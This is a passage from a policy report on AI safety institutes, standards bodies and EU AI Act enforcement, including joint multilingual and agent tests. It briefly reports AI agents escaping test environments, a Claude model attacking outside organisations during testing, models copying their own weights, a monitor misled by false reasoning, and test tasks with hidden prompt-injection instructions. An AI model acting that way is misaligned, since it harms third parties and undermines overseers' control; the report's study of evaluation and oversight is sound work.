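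Open talk of national advantage may make that influence harder to win. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, points out that governments can use technical standards as barriers to trade. Delegates who suspect an American draft favours American companies have a reason to vote against it, even if its test methods are sound.

The initiative is mostly about adoption, but its work on agents' identity is also relevant to loss of control. NIST took comments until 2 April on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on the subject. A good identity system would let a website check who operates an agent and what the operator allows it to do. Sinan Can Demir, the outsider who spotted the malicious code in July, could have used one to find out whose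 agent he was dealing with. But that agent was posing as several people, and an identity system does little against an agent that does not disclose that it is one, unless the website also verifies its human users.

For urgent matters, an agency can link new advice to a document that companies already use. NIST, NSA and CISA did this in their practices for incidents involving AI agents, citing specific controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework throughout. A company that follows the framework can add the new practices to its existing procedures without waiting for a standard.

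### Who writes standards in Britain

UK AISI is neither part of a standards body nor paired with one. Its three listed routes to impact are informing governments, acting as a technical partner to developers, and "international protocols". For the third, it turns its main findings into best practices, standards and protocols, then tries to get developers, users and other countries to agree on them. BSI handles formal standards, while the National Physical Laboratory specialises in measurement. Both work with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, on the AI Standards Hub, which helps people follow and contribute to AI standards.

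The clearest British example of guidance becoming a standard came from elsewhere in government. The technology department published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that spring. This took only months because an ETSI committee can approve a specification without the long series of national votes that an ISO standard needs. The subject was also easier, because the code covers security practices that engineers already broadly agreed on, such as protecting data and managing access, and does not set tests for dangerous capabilities.

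The institute's own methods seem to spread mostly without formal standards. The partners it names in the introduction to its research agenda include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but no standards body. Inspect, its open-source testing software, may have done more than formal standards to spread its methods. The international network's guide directs testers to Inspect for ready-made benchmarks and to the institute's advice on marking long answers. Someone who installs Inspect can run tests in a common way the same day. The institute can also change the software without anyone else's consent, which is convenient for researchers but may worry a company whose certificate depends on the result.

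### What ISO and IEC have done on the three risks

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was developing 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Thirty-nine countries took part and 26 observed. The subcommittee's work had covered terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management, and most of it concerned AI in general rather than the most capable models.

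The best-known AI standard from ISO and IEC is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the auditor doesn't have to test whether the company's latest model can write an exploit.

On misuse, SC 42's guidance on risk management can help a company organise its response, and the subcommittee has started a project on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The SC 42 work closest to loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how to design a system so that a person or another system can take over, but it does not include a test of whether a frontier model would try to prevent this. None of the SC 42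 work described in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* measures manipulation.

Few SC 42 projects have dealt with measurement. Lane quotes NIST's observation that none of them covered how AI systems already in use affect society. ISO and IEC start work when their members propose it, rather than setting their own agenda. A standard for uplift studies, for example, will need a national body to propose it, and that body will probably need an institute to supply the method.

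### Three ways for institutes to take part

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. It rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Group | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
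| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. According to the paper, the three groups will probably work in parallel. For instance, the Seoul group could write a standard quickly and submit it to SC 42 later.

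Events since 2024 give some support to the first row. The international network, which has nearly the same members, published a guide seven months after its San Diego meeting. But the guide is advice on how to run tests and contains no safety thresholds. Thresholds would require governments to agree on how much risk to accept, and in September 2026 the White House was asking American companies to keep new models from British testers. The paper also noted that most institutes, including the British one, would need a wider mandate and more staff to act as standards bodies.

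Cooperation between the United States and China looks less likely than it did in 2024. The US centre now tests Chinese models partly to track a competitor. The paper suggested that the two countries cooperate on incident response, but in October 2026 three American agencies published practices for it on their own. Incident response still suits cooperation, because a country can explain how to shut down a runaway agent without revealing how its best models work.

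Working through SC 42 requires the least political agreement. Each country has one seat, which its national standards body already holds, so an institute would advise that body or have one of its researchers nominated to a working group. National standards bodies are generalists that depend on outside experts. Where most of those experts work for AI companies, the paper argues, an institute could represent the public. As of 2024, institutes had played little part in SC 42's work. Joining a working group requires no new statute or treaty, but it takes time that researchers could otherwise spend testing models.

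### Do institutes duplicate standards bodies?

If institutes write practices for testing AI while SC 42 writes standards for it, governments could be paying for the same work twice, and companies could receive conflicting advice. The clearest overlap so far, though, is within NIST. In August 2026 it published AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST also has AI 800-2 and the zero draft on testing, so a company that wants to test a chatbot would have to work out which of the three to follow.

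The work of NIST and SC 42 also overlaps on terminology. In November NIST (2026) published a draft set of terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them, though SC 42 already has its own terminology standard. The NIST draft is much more specialised, and NIST intends it to inform other standards. This is useful if a committee adopts the terms rather than inventing different ones, which would be a nuisance.

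The institutes and SC 42 mostly do different jobs in testing. An institute can try out a method on an unreleased model, work with classified information and discard the method a month later. A committee can do none of this, but its approval can influence countries that had no part in the research. The Atlantic Council argued in 2024 that institutes should take their testing work to SC 42 so that more countries would adopt it, and that the institutes could learn from the committee in return. On this view, the main failure would be for methods to stay within the institutes. The slow progress of the zero draft and the institutes' small part in SC 42 suggest that this is the bigger problem at present.

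The criticism about duplication would be much stronger if the Seoul countries began to issue standards. Companies would then have two sources of international standards, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* itself expects resistance from the established bodies. Submitting each text to SC 42 would reduce the conflict but also slow the work, and speed was the reason for having a separate group.

The effects of any duplication are not yet known, because hardly anyone measures what standards achieve. Lane quotes NIST's finding that most standards bodies do not track the effects of their standards after publication. Lane suggests collecting data on companies both before and after a standard appears. Only comparing companies that adopt a standard with those that don't could mislead, since the adopters may have been more careful from the start. It is still possible to collect the earlier data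 for standards on testing frontier models, because most of them do not exist yet.

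## How EU law joins the AI Office to European standards bodies

The EU's AI Act gives legal roles to the EU AI Office and the European standards bodies. The office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. The standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. No such standards exist yet for general-purpose models, so a code of practice partly takes their place.

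### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission set it up by its own decision in early 2024, much as ministers set up the British and American institutes, but the office's powers over companies come from the AI Act. The office supervises companies day to day, and the Commission takes the formal decisions.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the articles that contain the Commission's enforcement powers.

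| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To order risk reduction, it needs serious concerns from an evaluation |
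| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the limit would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million.

The UK institute and the US centre have no comparable powers. But the Act doesn't create a licensing system, so a provider may release a model without the office's approval. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, although lawyers dispute how far the Act covers models still in testing.

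The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, widened the office's responsibilities in July 2026. The office now supervises many AI systems as well as models, where the same company or corporate group makes both. For example, it supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as the GPT models behind it. The law also provides for on-site inspections and periodic penalties when supervising such systems.

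The office may not have enough staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The UK institute, which has no enforcement role, has well over twice as many technical staff. The amending law calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent technical experts, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

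Outsiders can supply some of the information that a small staff would miss. The office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

### What counts as systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that depend on the model.

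A fault in one hospital's chatbot would not meet this definition. A capability that let thousands of people attack hospitals might.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a first test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

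C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. One with 70 billion weights and the same data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and falls below it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does pose such a risk. This flexibility matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

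### The four risks in the code of practice

The Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. It gives little detail on how to do this. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote a code of practice to supply that detail, with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

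That chapter names four risks that signatories must assess for every model with systemic risk.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to build |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
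| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions |

The US centre's list of functions covers only the first and third, so a company that prepares for the centre's tests will have done only part of what the code requires.

The AI Act has also banned harmful AI-based manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. The ban applies to AI systems that manipulate people harmfully, while the code requires a provider to consider what others could do with its model before anyone has built such a system.

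### From risk identification to incident reporting

Suppose a signatory is developing a model that may be good at writing exploits. The signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess and manage systemic risk, and sends it to the AI Office. It then identifies the risks. It must include the four in the table and look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it describes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model against several hospitals at once.

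The provider then analyses the risks. It gathers general evidence, such as research on similar models, and runs the kind of evaluations that institutes use for each risk. It usually has to bring in independent external evaluators too. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do.

The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have set its own risk levels in advance, tied to measurable capabilities where possible, and must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, it has to add protection, or delay, restrict or withdraw the model. NIST's misuse guidance also lets developers set their own levels, but in the EU a regulator can question the choice.

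Protection includes safeguards against misuse and security against theft of the weights. By the time the model goes on the market, the provider must send the AI Office a report describing the model, the risk assessment and the reasons for release. Both documents come from the company, which prompted campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell to write an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to develop its own capacity to check what providers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored.

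A provider also has to make particular people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of a product team might own it, a chief risk officer might monitor it, and auditors might provide assurance. These people need money, information and computing power for this work. Separating these roles matters most shortly before a launch, when the product team has the strongest reason to call a risk acceptable.

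After release, a signatory must also monitor how the model behaves in use and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
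| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

While an incident is unresolved, updates follow at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, on copyright and transparency, were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or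 had not published summaries of their training data.

By then the office had harder cases to consider: OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's report that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

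The Commission's language became firmer in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 9 October 2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

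On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So by 6 December 2026 the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers in these two cases.

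Whether it can go further is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

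The text of the Act offers some support for both readings. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did act on the real internet, but nobody had planned a real-world test. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main pre-training run, so a provider must assess systemic risk well before release. That duty would mean little if the Commission could never examine what happened in that period. The narrower reading has the advantage of protecting research that never leads to a product. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

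### How a European standard gains legal effect

The Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, for standards that cover particular requirements of the Act. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, assigns the drafting to working groups of experts. National standards bodies then comment and vote. If the text passes, each body publishes it as a national standard, and the Commission checks whether it covers the legal requirements. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

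One AI standard, EN 18286, had completed this route by late 2026. It sets out a quality management system, which is a company's internal arrangements for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Their July announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), already called it harmonised, but the legal benefit came only with the Commission's decision citing the standard, which took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

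The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A company that sells such software and follows EN 18286 can expect authorities to presume that its quality management complies. The presumption does not extend to the software's accuracy or human oversight, because other standards will cover those subjects. Authorities can still find a breach if the evidence is strong enough.

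EU law classes a system as high-risk because of its intended use, and a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. Europe's first AI standards cover loan-scoring programs, which are outside the UK institute's priorities, but no European standard covers frontier models that can write exploits.

### The code as a substitute

The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points providers to the code, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

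A code of practice is only partly comparable to a harmonised standard. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard appears, and the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, the amending law confirms that codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's risk assessment, the signature is evidence in the company's favour, but the office must still judge the assessment.

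The experts finished the code in less than a year, and the AI Office can have it updated without ballots in every member country. A standard would give companies more legal certainty, but it would need agreed methods for measuring uplift, loss of control and manipulation, and the institutes and developers currently hold most of that knowledge. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the first one took as long as EN 18286, it would arrive in mid-2030.

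### Late standards and a new timetable

The Commission requested its first AI standards in May 2023, in ten areas, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed. In October 2025 they agreed to let late drafts skip the final vote if the earlier vote was positive. A year later, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited.

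National governments were also late. By March 2026, only eight member states had named the single contact point for supervision that was due by August 2025. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the missing standards and the delays in setting up national enforcement as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
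| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies know when the rules begin but may again have to comply without the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time. The postponement does solve one problem, since companies can hardly design products around unfinished standards, but it doesn't answer her objection to the requirements themselves.

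If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and these give the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. It would then need the technical expertise it had hoped to get from the committees.

### Private bodies and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but their standards can determine in practice what a law requires. For example, the Act calls for "appropriate" human oversight of some systems, and a standard has to define that word precisely enough for engineers to build to it and auditors to check it. Such choices can affect whether a person wrongly refused a job can find out why. Critics argue that elected legislators should make these choices.

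Defenders reply that the Commission writes the request and can refuse to cite the resulting standard, and that companies may comply in another way. The Court of Justice of the EU has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since a 2016 case about building materials, so judges can interpret them. These checks are real, but a Commission that has waited three years for a text is under pressure to accept it, and most companies will follow the standard because proving compliance another way costs more.

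A related objection is that a large company can pay an engineer to attend drafting meetings for years, while a charity or a small firm often can't. CEN and CENELEC point out that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps to fund such groups. But ANEC can only comment and persuade, because only the national standards bodies can vote. Its involvement shows that consumers were represented in the drafting, but gives little indication of how often their arguments prevailed over industry's.

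The code of practice is free to read online, whereas DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. A company that needed ten standards at that price would pay about €1,500. This is trivial for a developer of frontier models, but a rejected job applicant might reasonably object to paying to read rules that affect her case. Standards bodies answer that sales fund their work. The Court of Justice weakened that argument in March 2024, when it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards on toy safety.

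## Institutes in other countries and their international network

EU law ties the AI Office to the European standards bodies. In other countries the connection is looser and depends on which agency hosts the institute and how its staff spend their time. Japan's institute takes part directly in formal standards work, while Singapore's concentrates on tools and trials that may lead to standards later. In some other countries, the "institute" is a coalition of existing laboratories.

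### Japan

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 inside a public technology agency, IPA. The economy ministry, METI, and the Digital Agency oversee IPA, and METI also runs the committee that represents Japan in ISO. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part in the institute, and the Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews policy (J-AISI, 2026). J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this "virtual organization" finds it hard to respond quickly.

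The Japanese institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. It put the UK institute's staff at about 200. A national plan of December 2025 called for doubling the Japanese institute's staff immediately, and JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister wants it to approach the size of the UK institute. Recruitment may be difficult because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what the institute can offer them.

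The institute defines AI safety more broadly than its British counterpart, and includes fairness, privacy and transparency. One of its guides sets out what to look for when evaluating an AI system. Another explains red teaming, with a worked example from the first attack scenario to the final report. Since September 2025, companies have been able to download open-source software that puts both guides into practice. According to 日本時事新聞, a newer project, JAI-Trust, is building Japanese benchmarks in eight groups: bias, risks from conversation with AI, false information, risks in particular fields, jailbreaks, leaks, agents and security.

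Few institutes are as close to formal standards work as Japan's. In the year to March 2026, its staff attended both general meetings of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. They also helped run the Japanese committee that follows SC 42 and coordinated its review of drafts before votes. They chaired the committees drafting Japanese versions of two international standards, one on assessing an AI system's impact and one on the bodies that audit AI management. This is much of what *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* recommended in 2024. But these standards concern procedures for companies and auditors, and the institute's tests of whether models can write exploits have not become standards.

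The institute's priorities may be shifting towards security. In March 2026 it had six teams, including one for standards. Its chart from July shows three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Standards work could continue within any of them.

The government's priorities moved in the same direction. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* describes a draft plan from June that stressed AI-assisted cyberattacks and promised tools for detecting AI-generated content. In November the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). A government panel then outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and add penalties to the 2025 AI law (*Japan to Revise AI Law to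 Introduce Penalties*, 2026). The institute is not a regulator. It has signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A Japanese framework for AI incidents

J-AISI also writes guidance for organisations that want to assess their readiness for AI incidents. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) treats incidents as inevitable, so an organisation has to be able to notice and contain them as well as prevent them. It defines an AI incident as unexpected behaviour that breaks ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that an organisation or society will tolerate.

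The framework extends NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which NIST did not write for systems whose behaviour changes while they run. It adds two criteria. Observability is how far staff can monitor an AI system's data, internal state and reasons for its decisions in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the damage, ideally by stopping only the faulty part.

| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
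|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | Ideal | Limited control |
| **Staff cannot observe the system** | Limited observation | Unmanaged situation |

Suppose a shop's AI purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong goods. Ideally, staff trace the orders to a supplier's corrupted price list and block purchases from that supplier alone. With limited control, they can find the cause but cannot stop the orders. With limited observation, they can switch the agent off but don't know what went wrong, so they will probably halt all purchasing. The UK institute was in a similar position in July 2026, when its staff could stop the agents but had not seen what they were doing.

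The grid can help a manager decide which weakness to fix first. It is less useful for comparing organisations, because two companies with the same system could place themselves in different squares. The institute describes the framework as conceptual and expects detailed procedures to follow. It also suggests that an AI system could judge the cause and extent of an incident. This might speed up the response, but false reasoning could mislead that system, as Anthropic concluded about one of its own monitors. The framework addresses loss of control within a single organisation, mainly so that its business can continue.

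### Singapore

Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money. The university supplies researchers but has no authority over companies. The institute works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which handles digital policy, while Enterprise Singapore represents the country in ISO.

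Singapore's main strength is practical testing. Its open-source software, Moonshot, runs benchmarks much as Britain's Inspect does, and IMDA publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The institute is particularly interested in testing whole systems, such as a bank's chatbot with its filters and databases. In a July 2026 paper, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute discusses how testers can build realistic environments and measure both a system's result and how the system reached it.

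Singapore's government has run a pilot in which specialist firms test other companies' AI applications. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, the digital ministry said the pilot would shape future standards for AI assurance and help the market for independent testing grow. This approach suits a small country that cannot dictate terms to American or Chinese developers but can make its testers useful abroad. Such testing is better at finding everyday faults, such as leaks of customer data, than at showing whether a frontier model would try to escape oversight.

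### Institutes, coalitions and programmes

South Korea has a full institute, which opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory whose engineers also work on international standards. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a statutory basis, which the British and American bodies lack. In October 2026 the institute held its first technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart. 日本時事新聞 reports that 30 people attended and that the Korean institute presented its red-teaming work on models that handle images and sound as well as text.

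Canada launched its institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the industry department and funds research through the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR. The Standards Council of Canada, a separate body, has run a pilot assessment in the financial sector with the accounting firm EY. In a paper for the international network, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help people make weapons or defeat safeguards.

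Australia joined the network before it had its own institute. Its industry department took part with help from researchers at Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In November 2025 the government announced an institute that would begin work in early 2026. Standards Australia, an independent organisation, handles national standards.

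India's AI Safety Institute is a programme that the government announced in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, which promotes the country's AI industry. Universities and other partners carry out the research. The programme emphasises Indian languages, Indian data and domestically developed tools. The Bureau of Indian Standards represents the country in ISO.

The French government formed a coalition called INESIA in early 2025 from existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the measurement laboratory LNE, without creating a new legal entity. LNE also certifies products, so the coalition has experience in issuing certificates based on test results. INESIA advises evaluators with limited budgets to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones.

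In February 2025, several Chinese universities and laboratories presented a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as their counterpart to foreign institutes. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has been more explicit about loss of control. Its 2024 governance framework mentioned AI systems copying themselves and trying to take control from humans.

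Among the institutes and coalitions, South Korea's institute is the clearest about loss of control, which it named as one of its subjects at its launch. None gives manipulation as much prominence as the UK institute does. Japan comes closest, with its benchmarks on conversation and false information. A Japanese policy paper of October 2026 also lists emotional dependence among the risks of generative AI in schools. Singapore and India put language, culture and practical use first, and Japan devotes much of its effort to industry, with trials in healthcare and robotics. These priorities are reasonable for countries that import most of their frontier models, since a foreign developer may never have tested its safeguards in Malay or Telugu.

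### The network and its new name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India and China are not members. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared ways to interpret the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It imposed no duties, and the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four priorities.

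In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the UK as the network's coordinator, and the UK still had that role in July 2026.

The network's stated purpose changed along with its name. Its founding statement was about understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI, whereas its July 2026 guide is about building trust and supporting "confident adoption". The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved. It also has a practical advantage, because governments can agree on how to calculate a margin of error even if they disagree about which risks are serious.

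### The key practices on evaluation

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains them. In short, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in normal use;
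- check quality, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These points are sensible but general. Members left five questions open. One, which concerns the purpose of an institute, is whether an evaluation should begin with a risk model, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. The UK institute's work on misuse begins with one. A test of general ability on a public benchmark often doesn't, and officials may then learn little about danger from the score.

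By July, members had published papers on three of the other questions: what to prioritise, what to disclose, and how to test whole systems. The network's guide from the same month turns some of the principles into instructions. For example, it tells testers not to refine their prompts on the tasks they use for the final score. A tester with 200 tasks might use five for first experiments, 145 to refine the prompts, and 50 for the final run. Without this separation, the prompts could suit the final tasks too well and make the model look more capable than it is.

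### Joint tests in ten languages

Members have published three joint tests, which they designed mainly to improve their methods. The British, American and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. For the second, in February 2025, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The testers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Other institutes produced more than 6,000 new prompts by translating these or checking machine translations. A third language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators checked its judgements.

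Safeguards generally worked slightly worse outside English, though results were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, they tended to avoid a direct refusal, which speakers might find impolite. A grader that only looked for warnings or for the word "no" could mistake harmful answers for safe ones, or indirect refusals for compliance. The results come from one run per language and few annotators, so they are better evidence about how to grade answers than about which language is safest.

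### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested how models behave when they can use tools. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the work on cyber-attacks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so an agent could appear to transfer money without affecting anyone. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A few were risky because the request was vague, such as one to send information to someone who shared a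 name with another person.

Two models acted as agents and two others judged them. Human annotators also assessed the agents' behaviour, and the pass rates below are theirs.

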